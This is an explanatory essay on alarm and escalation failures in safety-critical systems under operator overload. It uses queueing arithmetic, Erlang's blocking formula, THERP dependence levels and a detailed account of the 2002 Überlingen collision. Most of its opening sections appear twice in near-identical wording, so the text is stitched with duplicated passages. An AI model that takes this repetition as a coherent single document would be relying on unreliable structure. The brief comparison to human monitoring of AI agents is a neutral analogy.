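# Why backup alarms and escalation channels fail when operators are overloaded

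## How a warning reaches someone who can act

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or cause large-scale damage, such as a nuclear reactor, a sector of controlled airspace or a power grid. Engineers fit these systems with alarms, which alert an operator to a condition that needs a timely response. They often add a backup alarm, a second warning from another device or person, in case the first one fails. Both alarms rely on a fallback operator, who must notice and act when automatic protection fails or someone has switched it off. Often the operator can't fix the problem alone and has to escalate, which means passing the warning to someone with the authority or means to act. Companies that run AI agents use a similar arrangement, in which software monitors what the agents do and alerts a human on call.

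Backup alarms and escalation channels mostly work on a quiet day. But an event that sets off one alarm tends to set off several others and give the operator extra work in the same few minutes. Escalation also tends to run over a shared channel, meaning a telephone line, radio frequency or message queue that carries both urgent and routine traffic. In July 2002 a controller in Karlsruhe saw two aircraft converging near Überlingen, in southern Germany, and could not get a telephone call through to the lone controller in Zurich who was responsible for them. Simple arithmetic about queues, busy lines and joint failures explains much of what happens in cases like this.

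### From sensor to action

*Alarm initiated activities* (Stanton, 1994) gives the example of an operator who is filling a tank from a storage vessel through a pipe with a valve and a pump. The pump overheats. A sensor must detect the heat, and the alarm system must present it, say with a tone and a flashing line on a screen. The operator, who is busy setting up equipment further along the process, must notice the alarm and then work out what caused it. The alarm doesn't help much with this, because there are several possible causes: the pump may have a fault, the storage vessel may be empty, the pipe may have a blockage or a leak, or the valve may be closed. The operator must then decide whether to stop the pump or open the valve. To extend Stanton's example, suppose only a colleague on the plant floor can reach the valve. The operator must then send a request, and the colleague must walk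 over and act on it.

Each of these stages has a limited capacity. A sensor measures one thing in one place. A screen shows a limited number of alarms before new ones push old ones off. Noticing, understanding and deciding all take the same operator's attention. A telephone line carries one conversation, and the colleague can stand at only one valve at a time. The chain handles warnings no faster than its slowest stage, so if that stage is the operator, adding sensors only lengthens the backlog.

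Researchers divide the process from warning to action in different ways. Mileti and Peek (2000), who write about warning the public of nuclear emergencies, divide a warning system into detection, emergency management and public response. Stanton looks only at the operator and finds six activities: observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct and monitor. Operators do not go through all six every time. Control desk engineers report that they quickly judge whether to ignore an alarm, watch it, try an easy fix or look for the cause. They say that even when they suspect a deeper problem, they may try to clear the alarm first, "just to see what happens". One alarm can therefore take a few seconds and the next a quarter of an hour, and this difference greatly affects how long everything else waits.

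### Three ways to lose a warning

Sometimes the system never raises the alarm because the sensor has broken, the alarm software has stopped, or somebody silenced it after too many false alarms. The operator cannot tell this from a quiet shift. A backup alarm is a good remedy, as long as whatever stopped the main alarm has not also stopped the backup.

In other cases the alarm sounds and the operator doesn't take it in. Stanton lists reasons from the psychologist Neville Moray: the signal may be hard to pick out from the noise, the operator may expect something else and misread it, attention may be on other variables, or there may be too much information. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, estimate that when ten alarms sound at once, the chance that an operator fails to respond to a given one is 0.05, with an uncertainty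 factor of five. On average, an operator would miss one alarm in every two such episodes. This estimate is rough. The procedure accompanies Swain and Guttmann's 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, for decades a standard source of human error estimates, and Bell and Swain say that most of the handbook's estimates are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. Still, a backup alarm clearly does much less good here, because it adds an eleventh alarm to the ten already sounding.

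Finally, the operator may understand the warning but be unable to pass it on, because the line is busy or nobody with authority answers. Better displays don't solve this problem. The operator needs either another way to reach someone with authority or permission to act without them.

In all three cases the record may show only that nobody acted, and an investigator who looks no further can easily recommend the wrong fix. Adding alarms might help when a warning was missing, but it makes the warnings that do arrive harder to take in.

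### The operator as a queue

The simplest model of how long an alarm waits for a busy operator treats the operator as a single server who deals with one alarm at a time. People seem to work roughly like this. Stanton describes experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which subjects dealing with one fault would not act on another, and preferred to take faults one after the other.

Let alarms arrive at random at an average rate λ, and let the operator handle them at an average rate μ, in order of arrival, with handling times that follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long). Utilisation is the ratio ρ = λ/μ. In the long run the chance of finding exactly n alarms waiting or in hand is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, which makes the average number ρ/(1 − ρ). Dividing by the arrival rate gives the mean time from arrival to completion:

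mean time = 1/(μ − λ)

The time depends on the difference between the two rates, which approaches zero as the operator nears full load. The table below assumes an operator who needs two minutes per alarm on average, and so can handle 30 an hour. Its last column gives the share of alarms that take longer than five minutes, which under these assumptions is e^(−(μ − λ)t), where t is five minutes.

| Alarms per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to completion | Average number waiting or in hand | Share taking over 5 minutes |
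| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 | 29% |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 | 61% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 | 78% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 29 | 92% |

Going from 27 alarms an hour to 29 adds about 7% to the work and triples the average delay. At 30, the backlog keeps growing and the average never stabilizes. A manager who sees that an operator handling 27 alarms an hour has six free minutes in that hour might reasonably think there is room for a bit more.

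The variation in handling times matters almost as much as the load. At 27 alarms an hour, the average wait before the operator starts on an alarm is 18 minutes. It would be 9 minutes if every alarm took exactly two minutes, and 45 if most took seconds and a few took very long, with the same two-minute mean but a standard deviation of four minutes. *Queue & AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to office work that people share with AI systems, with human attention as the server, and finds that routing more tasks through AI changes waiting times by changing both the average amount of human work and its variability. The paper also accounts for errors that slip past review and come back to the same team as corrections or complaints. Even a small amount of returning work does harm. If an alarm has a one-in-ten chance of returning each time the operator closes it, 27 new alarms an hour become 30 pieces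 of work, which at two minutes each fill the whole hour.

Treating μ as a constant is also a problem. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) surveys models in which a server's speed depends on how hard it has worked recently, and mentions air traffic control as a case where the server is human. Suppose the operator receiving 27 alarms an hour tires and takes two and a quarter minutes per alarm instead of two. Capacity drops to 26.7 alarms an hour, below the arrival rate, so a queue that was only slow now grows without limit.

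Adding a second operator can reduce delays by much more than half. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models tasks that an AI system escalates to a pool of human experts who share one queue. At 27 alarms an hour, adding a second person to such a queue cuts the mean time from 20 minutes to about 2.5. This assumes that either person can take any alarm and that they spend no time coordinating, which is optimistic in an emergency.

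#### Bursts

Long-run averages also understate delays, because emergencies come in bursts. If 30 alarms arrive at an even pace over half an hour and the operator handles one every two minutes, 15 are left at the end of the half hour. The next alarm to arrive waits 30 minutes if the operator takes them in order.

A backlog can remain after a burst of alarms ends. Suppose an operator who can handle 30 alarms an hour is 15 behind. If arrivals then drop to 15 an hour, clearing the backlog takes another hour. If they drop only to 27, it takes five hours. The average alarm rate over the whole shift could still look manageable, which is one reason industry guidance also limits alarms over short periods.

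#### What priority ordering changes

If the most urgent alarms go to the front of the queue, the alarm that arrives after the burst waits only until the operator finishes the current alarm and any other urgent ones ahead of it, instead of waiting half an hour. In the steady case, suppose 3 of the 27 alarms an hour are urgent. Without priorities, alarms wait an average of 18 minutes before the operator starts on them. With priorities, urgent alarms wait an average of 2 minutes and routine ones wait 20.

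Priorities are well worth using, but they don't reduce the total amount of work, and somebody has to decide what counts as urgent. If the designers have labelled most alarms as high priority, the urgent ones are back in a long queue. If they have given a dangerous condition a low priority, its alarm waits longer than it would have with no priorities. The operator can't easily do the sorting, because spending 15 seconds on each of 27 alarms an hour would take almost seven minutes, more than the six that were free, so the ranking has to be right before the alarm reaches the screen.

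Ranking the alarms also doesn't settle whether the operator should stop working on the current one. Stanton points out that an alarm that attracts attention necessarily distracts from something else, perhaps something important. He argues that the system should show that a problem is waiting and interrupt the operator only when the alarm merits immediate action.

### Lines that cannot queue

An ordinary telephone line has no queue. A caller who finds it engaged hears a busy tone, and the person at the other end may never learn that anyone tried. Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician who studied telephone traffic, worked out how often this happens. The unit of traffic now carries his name: one erlang is enough talk to occupy one line continuously, for example twenty three-minute calls in an hour. If callers offer a erlangs to c lines, the share of calls that fail is

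B = (aᶜ/c!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!)

One line offered one erlang of traffic rejects 1/(1 + 1), or half, of the calls. With the same traffic, two lines reject (1/2)/(1 + 1 + 1/2), or a fifth. Three reject a sixteenth, and it takes five to reject fewer than one in a hundred. A single line has exactly enough minutes for all the calls, but it loses half of them because they arrive at random. Some arrive while the line is busy, and at other times the line sits idle.

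The formula assumes that callers act independently, that any free line will do, and that a caller who gets the busy tone gives up. Emergencies violate at least the first and last of these assumptions, because one event prompts many people to call in the same minutes, and people with something urgent to report do not give up. If half the rejected callers try again at random moments, the single line faces about 1.41 erlangs of attempts and rejects 59% of them instead of 50%. More callers get through in the end, but each attempt is less likely to succeed, including the first attempt by someone with a warning. If everyone redials until connected, the number of attempts never stabilizes.

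The formula does not include what a call is about, so a report of an imminent collision is as likely to be rejected as a question about next week's rota. A separate line for urgent calls would reject far fewer of them. If those calls add up to three minutes an hour, it rejects only about one in 21.

### Why the backup fails along with the alarm

People usually justify a human backup by multiplying failure rates. If the alarm fails 1 time in 100 and the operator misses the condition 1 time in 10, then both fail 1 time in 1,000. This is correct only if the operator still misses just 1 in 10 when the alarm has failed, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

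The most obvious way a protection and its backup can fail together is common-cause failure, in which one event disables both. For example, the power cut that silences the alarm may also blank the operator's screen. Reliance on the alarm can also weaken the operator's own monitoring, because an operator who trusts the alarm has less reason to check the system. Stanton, discussing experiments by Wickens and Kessel, suggests that taking people out of the control loop may reduce their attention to the system's state.

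Load can have the same effect without shared equipment or complacency. Suppose conditions are quiet 90% of the time, and during those periods the alarm fails 0.5% of the time and the operator 5%. Conditions are hectic the other 10% of the time, and then the alarm fails 5.5% of the time and the operator 55%. On average, the alarm still fails 1 time in 100 and the operator 1 in 10, as before. Even if the two fail independently within each condition, they fail together 3.25 times in 1,000, more than three times the rate given by multiplying the averages, because both are more likely to fail when conditions are hectic.

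Swain and Guttmann's handbook offers a rule for this kind of adjustment. It defines five levels of dependence between one human task and the next. Each level has a formula that starts from p, the chance of failing the second task if the two were independent, and gives the chance of failing it once the first has failed. The handbook wrote these rules for successive human actions, so applying them to a device followed by a person is a stretch, but it shows the size of the effect. With p = 0.1 for the operator and 1 in 100 for the alarm:

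| Level of dependence | Formula | Operator fails, given that the alarm failed | Both fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | p | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 14.5% | 1 in 690 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 23% | 1 in 440 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 55% | 1 in 180 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Under high dependence, joint failure is 5.5 times as likely as multiplying the two individual failure probabilities would suggest. Bell and Swain assign this level of dependence to two operators in a reactor control room during a leak. One works the panels, while the other is supposed to check his work but is concentrating mostly on directing a junior colleague by telephone. Bell and Swain judge that the second operator will catch about half of the first operator's errors.

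Choosing a level of dependence is a matter of judgment, and Bell and Swain say that there are "no cut-and-dried rules" for it. Yang and Park (2026) note in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook also gave no documented technical basis for the degrees of dependence in its formulas, and recommended that others revise them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park have now tried to estimate dependence from the errors of student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. On a scale where zero means independence and the handbook's "high" corresponds to 50%, the eight pairs of actions they print range from 20% to 100%. I would not rely much on those values either, because each pair rests on 12 to 16 trials with one or two joint failures, and they had to assume the underlying error rate.

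## How a warning reaches someone who can act

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or cause large-scale damage, such as a nuclear reactor, a sector of controlled airspace or a power grid. Engineers fit these systems with alarms, which alert an operator to conditions that need a timely response. They often add a backup alarm, a second warning from another device or person, in case the first one fails. A fallback operator is responsible for noticing and acting when automatic protection fails or someone has switched it off. Often the operator can't fix the problem alone and has to pass the warning to somebody with the authority or means to act, which is called escalation. Companies that run AI agents use a similar arrangement, in which monitoring software reads what the agents do and alerts a human on call.

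On a quiet day, a warning usually reaches someone who can act. But an event that sets off one alarm tends to set off several others, and it gives the operator extra work in the same few minutes. Escalation also tends to run over a shared channel, meaning a telephone line, radio frequency or message queue that carries both urgent and routine traffic. In July 2002 a controller in Karlsruhe saw two aircraft converging near Überlingen, in southern Germany, and could not get through by telephone to the lone controller in Zurich responsible for them. Fairly simple arithmetic about queues, busy lines and joint failures explains much of what happens in cases like this.

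### From sensor to action

*Alarm initiated activities* (Stanton, 1994) describes an operator filling a tank from a storage vessel through a pipe with a valve and a pump. The pump overheats. A sensor must detect the heat, and the alarm system must present it, say with a tone and a flashing line on a screen. The operator, who is busy setting up equipment further along the process, must notice the alarm. The operator must then work out the cause, which the alarm does little to identify. The pump may have a fault, the storage vessel may be empty, the pipe may be blocked or leaking, or the valve may be closed. Next, the operator must decide whether to stop the pump or open the valve. If, to extend Stanton's example, only a colleague on the plant floor can reach the valve, the operator must ask for help, and the colleague must walk over and act on the request.

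Each of these stages has a limited capacity. A sensor measures one thing in one place. A screen holds a certain number of lines before new alarms push the old ones off. Noticing, understanding and deciding all draw on the same person's attention. A telephone line carries one conversation, and the colleague can be at only one valve at a time. The chain handles warnings no faster than its slowest stage, so if that stage is the operator, adding sensors only lengthens the backlog.

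Researchers break the warning process into different stages. Mileti and Peek (2000), who write about warning the public of nuclear emergencies, divide a warning system into detection, emergency management and public response. Stanton looks only at the operator and finds six activities: observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct and monitor. Operators do not go through all six every time. Control desk engineers report that they quickly judge whether to ignore an alarm, watch it, try an easy fix or look for the cause. Even when they suspect a deeper problem, they say they may try to clear the alarm first, "just to see what happens". Handling an alarm can therefore take a few seconds or a quarter of an hour, which greatly affects how long everything else waits.

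### Three ways to lose a warning

Sometimes the system never raises the alarm because the sensor has broken, the alarm software has stopped, or somebody silenced the alarm after too many false ones. The operator sees what they would see on a quiet shift. A backup alarm is a good remedy unless whatever stopped the main alarm has also stopped the backup.

In other cases the alarm sounds and the operator doesn't take it in. Stanton lists reasons from the psychologist Neville Moray: the signal may be hard to pick out from the noise, the operator may expect something else and misread it, attention may be on other variables, or there may be too much information. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, estimate that when ten alarms sound at once, there is a 0.05 chance that an operator fails to respond to any given one, with an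 uncertainty factor of five. On average, then, an operator would miss one alarm in every two such episodes. Their procedure accompanies Swain and Guttmann's 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, for decades a standard source of human error estimates. The estimate is rough, because Bell and Swain say that most of the handbook's estimates are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. Still, a backup alarm clearly does much less good here, because it adds an eleventh alarm to the ten already sounding.

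Finally, the operator may understand the warning but be unable to pass it on, because the line is busy or nobody with authority picks up. The operator then needs another way to reach someone with authority, or permission to act without doing so, rather than a better display.

In all three cases, the record may show only that nobody acted, and an investigator who looks no further can easily recommend the wrong fix. Adding alarms might help when a warning was missing, but it makes it harder for operators to take in the warnings that do arrive.

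### The operator as a queue

The simplest model of how long an alarm waits for a busy operator treats the operator as a single server who deals with one alarm at a time. People do seem to work roughly like this. Stanton describes experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which subjects dealing with one fault would not act on another, and preferred to take faults one after the other.

Let alarms arrive at random at an average rate λ, and let the operator handle them at an average rate μ, in order of arrival, with handling times that follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long). Utilisation is the ratio ρ = λ/μ. In the long run the chance of finding exactly n alarms waiting or in hand is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, which makes the average number ρ/(1 − ρ). Dividing by the arrival rate gives the mean time from arrival to completion:

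mean time = 1/(μ − λ)

The time depends on the difference between the two rates, which approaches zero as the operator nears full load. For example, an operator who needs an average of two minutes per alarm can handle 30 an hour. The last column below gives the share of alarms that take longer than five minutes, which under these assumptions is e^(−(μ − λ)t), with t = 5 minutes.

| Alarms per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to completion | Average number waiting or in hand | Share taking over 5 minutes |
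| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 | 29% |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 | 61% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 | 78% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 29 | 92% |

Going from 27 alarms an hour to 29 adds about 7% to the work and triples the delay. At 30, the backlog keeps growing and the delay has no stable average. A manager who sees that an operator handling 27 alarms an hour has six free minutes might reasonably think there is room for a bit more.

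The variation in handling times matters almost as much as the load. At 27 alarms an hour, averaging two minutes each, an alarm waits an average of 18 minutes before the operator starts on it. If every alarm took exactly two minutes, the average wait would be 9 minutes. It would be 45 minutes if most alarms took seconds and a few took very long, with the same two-minute mean but a standard deviation of four minutes. *Queue & AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to work that people share with AI systems, treating human attention as the server. It finds that routing more tasks through AI affects waiting times by changing both the average amount of human work and its variability. The paper also counts errors that slip past review and come back to the same team as corrections or complaints. If even one alarm in ten returns each time the operator closes it, 27 new alarms an hour become 30 pieces of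 work, which fill the operator's whole hour.

Treating μ as a constant is also a problem. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) surveys models in which a server's speed depends on how hard it has worked recently, and mentions air traffic control as a case where the server is human. If the operator receiving 27 alarms an hour tires and takes two and a quarter minutes per alarm instead of two, capacity drops from 30 alarms an hour to 26.7. That is below the arrival rate, so the queue, which had been slow but stable, grows without limit.

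Adding a second operator can cut delays by much more than half. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models tasks that an AI system escalates to a pool of human experts who share one queue. When such a queue receives 27 alarms an hour, adding a second person reduces the mean time from alarm to resolution from 20 minutes to about 2.5. This assumes that either person can take any alarm and that they spend no time coordinating, which is optimistic in an emergency.

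### Bursts and priorities

Long-run averages understate delays because emergencies come in bursts. If alarms arrive evenly at 60 an hour for half an hour, and the operator works steadily at 30 an hour, the operator handles 15 of the 30 alarms and 15 are left. An alarm that arrives then will wait 30 minutes if the operator takes them in order.

The backlog remains after the burst ends. If arrivals then drop to 15 an hour, the operator reduces the backlog by 15 an hour and clears it in one hour. If arrivals drop only to 27 an hour, clearing it takes five hours. An average over the whole shift could look manageable and hide the backlog.

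Under priority ordering, urgent alarms go to the front of the queue, so one that arrives after the burst waits only for the operator to finish the current alarm and any other urgent ones ahead of it, rather than for half an hour. In the steady case, suppose 3 of the 27 alarms an hour are urgent. Priority ordering then cuts the average wait before the operator starts on an urgent alarm from 18 minutes to 2, and raises the wait for routine alarms from 18 minutes to 20.

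Prioritizing alarms helps a great deal, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of work, and somebody has to decide which alarms are urgent. If the designers have labelled most alarms as high priority, the urgent ones still wait in a long queue. If they have labelled a dangerous condition as low priority, its alarm waits longer than it would with no priorities at all. Alarms have to be ranked correctly before they reach the screen, because the operator can't easily rank them there. Spending 15 seconds on each of 27 alarms would take almost seven minutes an hour, and the operator had only six free.

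Ranking the alarms also doesn't determine whether the operator should stop handling the current one. Stanton points out that an alarm that attracts attention necessarily distracts from something else, which may be important. He argues that the system should show that a problem is waiting, and force an interruption only when the alarm needs immediate action.

### Lines that cannot queue

An ordinary telephone line has no queue. A caller who finds it engaged hears a busy tone, and the person at the other end may never learn that anyone tried. Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician who studied telephone traffic, worked out how often this happens. The unit of traffic now carries his name: one erlang is enough talk to occupy one line continuously, for example twenty three-minute calls in an hour. If callers offer a erlangs to c lines, the share of calls that fail is

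B = (aᶜ/c!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!)

One line offered one erlang of calls rejects 1/(1 + 1), or half of them. Two lines reject (1/2)/(1 + 1 + 1/2), or a fifth. Three reject a sixteenth, and it takes five to get below one in a hundred. A single line has exactly enough minutes for all the calls, but it loses half of them because they come at random. Some arrive during another call, and at other times the line sits idle.

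The formula assumes that callers act independently, that they can use any free line, and that they give up when they get a busy tone. Emergencies break at least two of these assumptions, because one event prompts many people to call within the same few minutes, and people with something urgent to report keep trying. If half the rejected callers try again at random moments, the single line faces about 1.41 erlangs of attempts and rejects 59% of them instead of 50%. More callers get through in the end, but each attempt is less likely to succeed, including the first attempt by someone with a warning. If everyone redials until connected, the number of attempts never settles at a stable level.

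The formula doesn't depend on what a call is about, so a report of an imminent collision is as likely to be rejected as a question about next week's rota. If urgent calls have a separate line, far fewer of them are rejected, only about one in 21 if they add up to three minutes an hour.

### Why the backup fails along with the alarm

The case for a human backup usually rests on multiplying the two failure rates. If the alarm fails 1 time in 100 and the operator misses the condition 1 time in 10, then both fail 1 time in 1,000. This is correct only if the operator still misses just 1 in 10 when the alarm has failed, which is doubtful for several reasons.

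A protection and its backup can fail together for several reasons. The most obvious is common-cause failure, in which one event disables both. For example, the power cut that silences the alarm may also blank the operator's screen. Another is reliance, because an operator who trusts the alarm has less reason to look at the screen. Stanton, discussing experiments by Wickens and Kessel, suggests that taking people out of the control loop may reduce the attention they pay to the system's state.

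Load can do the same even without shared equipment or complacency. In an invented example, conditions are quiet 90% of the time, and the alarm then fails 0.5% of the time and the operator 5%. Conditions are hectic the other 10% of the time, and the figures rise to 5.5% and 55%. On average, the alarm still fails 1 time in 100 and the operator 1 in 10, as before. Within each condition, the two fail independently. But because both fail more often in hectic conditions, they fail together 3.25 times in 1,000, more than three times the 1 in 1,000 found by multiplying the averages.

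Swain and Guttmann's handbook offers a rule for this kind of adjustment. It defines five levels of dependence between one human task and the next. Each level has a formula that starts from p, the basic chance of failing the second task, and gives the chance of failing it once the first has failed. Swain and Guttmann meant the formulas for successive human actions, so applying them to a device followed by a person is a stretch, but it shows the possible size of the effect. With p = 0.1 for the operator and a failure rate of 1 in 100 for the alarm:

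| Level of dependence | Formula | Operator fails, given that the alarm failed | Both fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | p | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 14.5% | 1 in 690 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 23% | 1 in 440 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 55% | 1 in 180 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Under high dependence, the joint failure is 5.5 times as likely as it would be if the two failures were independent and their probabilities could simply be multiplied. Bell and Swain assign this level of dependence to two operators in a reactor control room during a loss of coolant. One works the panels while the other is on the telephone, directing a junior colleague elsewhere in the plant. They judge that the operator on the telephone will catch about half of the errors made at the panels.

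Analysts have to judge the level of dependence because, as Bell and Swain say, there are "no cut-and-dried rules" for choosing one. The formulas also lack a firm basis. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook gave its degrees of dependence without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park have now tried to estimate dependence from the errors of student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. On a scale where zero means independence and the handbook's "high" corresponds to 50%, the eight pairs of actions they print range from 20% to 100%. These values also deserve little weight, because each pair rests on 12 to 16 trials with one or two joint failures, and Yang and Park had to assume the underlying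 error rate.

So nobody should design a control room around the figure of 5.5. Unless the operator somehow does better when the alarm fails than when it works, the joint failure rate in this example lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The human backup could therefore cut the failure rate tenfold or not at all. Narrowing that range for a particular control room would require counting how often its operators missed the condition when the alarm had failed, and a well-run plant has very few such occasions to count.

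## The Überlingen mid-air collision, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo jet at about 34,900 feet near Überlingen, just north of Lake Constance. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died. Investigators could reconstruct much of the accident to the second. It happened over Germany, but Germany had delegated this airspace to Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, whose controllers worked from Zurich.

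In principle, several safeguards protected the two flights. Zurich had a second controller on shift, a visual and an audible conflict alert, and two telephone systems. Both aircraft also carried a collision-avoidance system. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU), describes what happened to each safeguard. Times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

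### One controller, two workstations

Two controllers came on duty at 17:50. At about 21:15 one of them went to rest in a lounge, out of calling distance of the control room, and would normally have come back in the early morning. Skyguide's managers had known about this practice for years and tolerated it. Skyguide had once rostered three controllers at night, so that two could work while the third took a break. When staff shortages reduced the roster to two, controllers kept taking the long break.

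The remaining controller managed all of Zurich's airspace, with an assistant who was not qualified to control traffic. Nights were usually quiet enough for this. But neither controller knew at 21:15 that a delayed Airbus A320 was on its way to Friedrichshafen, a regional airport on the lake. To guide it in, the controller had to roll his chair to the next workstation and use a second radio frequency and a second radar screen, which showed the airspace at a different scale. Pilots on one frequency couldn't hear pilots on the other, so they sometimes called him at the same time. Skyguide's manual required an approach controller to give a landing aircraft unrestricted attention.

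Meanwhile the Boeing had asked to climb. The controller cleared it to flight level 360, roughly 36,000 feet, which it reached at 21:29:50. The Tupolev's crew, flying at the same level, first called him 21 seconds later. The aircraft were then about 64 nautical miles apart and approaching each other at right angles. He didn't notice the conflict. He could have seen it only on the radar, because the paper strips on his desk listed each flight's planned route, and he and other controllers had cleared both aircraft to fly more direct routes.

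At that point the controller could have fixed the problem by telling the Tupolev to descend 1,000 feet, which its flight plan required a little later anyway. According to the BFU, 21:33:49 was the last moment he could do this in the normal way and keep the required separation. He gave the instruction at 21:34:49, 43 seconds before the collision.

### What the maintenance took away

At about 21:10 technicians had come into the control room to change how Zurich divided its upper airspace into sectors, a job they expected to take six hours. They had to disconnect the controllers' screens from the main radar computer, which left the screens running in a fallback mode, and switch off the main telephone system.

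Fallback mode had no visual conflict alert, probably the most serious loss of function that night. The BFU estimates that the alert would have appeared on both radar screens about two and a half minutes before the collision, early enough for a routine instruction. The controller did not realise the alert was missing, and nothing on his screen indicated this. Neither controller had read the notices about the work, although their schedule allowed ten minutes a day to read them, but they would have learned little from them. A memorandum of 25 June mentioned fallback mode without explaining that the alert would disappear.

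The audible alert still worked, because the radar computer kept running in the background and had its own connection to a loudspeaker. It went off at 21:35:00, 32 seconds before the collision. Nobody in the room heard it, and later checks found no malfunction. The controller's workload can't be the whole explanation, even though busy people often miss sounds, because the technicians and the assistant missed it too. The alert sounded once and did not require anyone to acknowledge it. It came 11 seconds after the controller had begun telling the Tupolev to descend, so even if he had heard it, it could only have warned him of a conflict he thought he was already resolving.

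When a technician asked to switch off the main telephone, the controller refused because he needed it. A few minutes later the system manager, who was about to go home, asked again and assured him that it would be back in about 15 minutes and that he could use the backup line meanwhile. He agreed, and the direct lines to neighbouring control centres went dead after 21:23. Skyguide's manual required somebody to tell those centres but did not specify who, and nobody told them. The 15-minute estimate was correct, but the backup line developed a fault.

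The maintenance also disabled two smaller aids. One automatically labelled new aircraft on the radar with their flight details. The other was a scale bar for judging distances. Skyguide had introduced it in response to an incident in May 2001, when the same controller, also working alone, let two aircraft get too close.

Meanwhile, the maintenance was making his job harder. Fallback mode raised the minimum distance between aircraft from five nautical miles to seven. He had to match labels to aircraft by hand, deal with the technicians' requests and work around the telephone. In the queueing model, the maintenance both added arrivals and slowed the server. It kept him from providing the closer watch that is usually said to justify switching off an alarm during maintenance.

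Skyguide had rules for working alone, but they applied to the day shift. A controller could work a sector alone only if the radar and communications were working properly, the visual alert was on, and a supervisor checked the traffic frequently (BFU report, appendices beginning with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*). On 1 July the night shift met none of these conditions.

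Help was close by. A second system manager had stayed on for the maintenance, and Skyguide had assigned a member of its management to coordinate between controllers and technicians. Nobody had told the controller their roles. He took the coordinator for another technician and assumed that the system manager had gone home. The coordinator considered stepping in over the telephone problem, but by then the controller had found a way around it.

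### Two telephone failures

The controller needed to tell Friedrichshafen about the Airbus but could not get through on the backup line. The BFU counts seven recorded attempts and says they occupied his attention for an extended period, but it does not give their total length. He asked an assistant to find another number, which also failed. He then discussed relaying the message through Munich or calling the technicians, and decided to have the Airbus crew contact Friedrichshafen themselves. The emergency manual listed a mobile phone kept at the supervisor's desk, but the controller didn't know about it, and an assistant who did know never mentioned it.

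The control centre in Karlsruhe, which was due to take over the Boeing, had a working conflict alert that went off at 21:33:24. Its controllers began calling Zurich 12 seconds later and tried eleven times, even using a priority button. They heard a busy tone at first and later a ringing tone.

In early press coverage, Swissinfo reported Karlsruhe's explanation that the only available line was busy, while Clennell (2002), in *Swiss air traffic controller's telephone was not working*, reported that the main system was down. The final report supports Clennell's account. The direct line that Karlsruhe was calling belonged to the system that the technicians had switched off, so the busy tone almost certainly did not mean that somebody was talking on it, but the caller had no way to tell. Erlang's formula for congested lines does not apply here, and redialling could not help until the technicians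 had restored the system.

Fixing the backup line would not have connected these calls either, because Zurich had no way to divert incoming calls from the direct lines to the backup, which used the public telephone network. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* attributes the neighbouring centres' trouble to an incorrectly programmed backup system. BFU refers only to a technical defect, and its more detailed account suggests that this defect distracted the Zurich controller, while a separate problem, the lack of any diversion, kept Karlsruhe from getting through. The Karlsruhe controllers had Zurich's public number, in the agreement between the two centres, but decided there was no time to try it.

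The main phone system came back at 21:34:37, but nobody told the controller. Between 21:34:44 and the collision, it logged three calls from Karlsruhe and one from Friedrichshafen, none of which he answered. He was busy with the conflict and then with the Airbus, and the BFU thinks it very probable that he also ignored the ringing because he believed the system was still out of service.

Karlsruhe could transmit directly to pilots on 121.5 MHz, the international emergency frequency. But the rules required its controllers to coordinate any action outside their own airspace with the controller responsible for it, whom they could not reach. The BFU defends their decision not to broadcast, arguing that a broadcast would have confused everyone and very probably would not have prevented the collision. It could not establish whether either crew had the frequency selected.

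The doubt about the frequency is a good reason to expect little from a broadcast. The argument that a broadcast would have caused confusion is weaker, at least for the first minute, because Karlsruhe had the Boeing's flight details and could have called it by name over a minute before either aircraft's own system gave its crew an instruction. Still, the controllers would have had to break a clear rule within seconds, with no guidance on what to say.

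### Contradictory instructions in the cockpit

The last protection was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which does not depend on anything on the ground. Each aircraft's unit exchanges signals with the other's and estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest. According to the FAA, at this altitude it issues a traffic advisory when about 48 seconds remain, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two units coordinate these instructions so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

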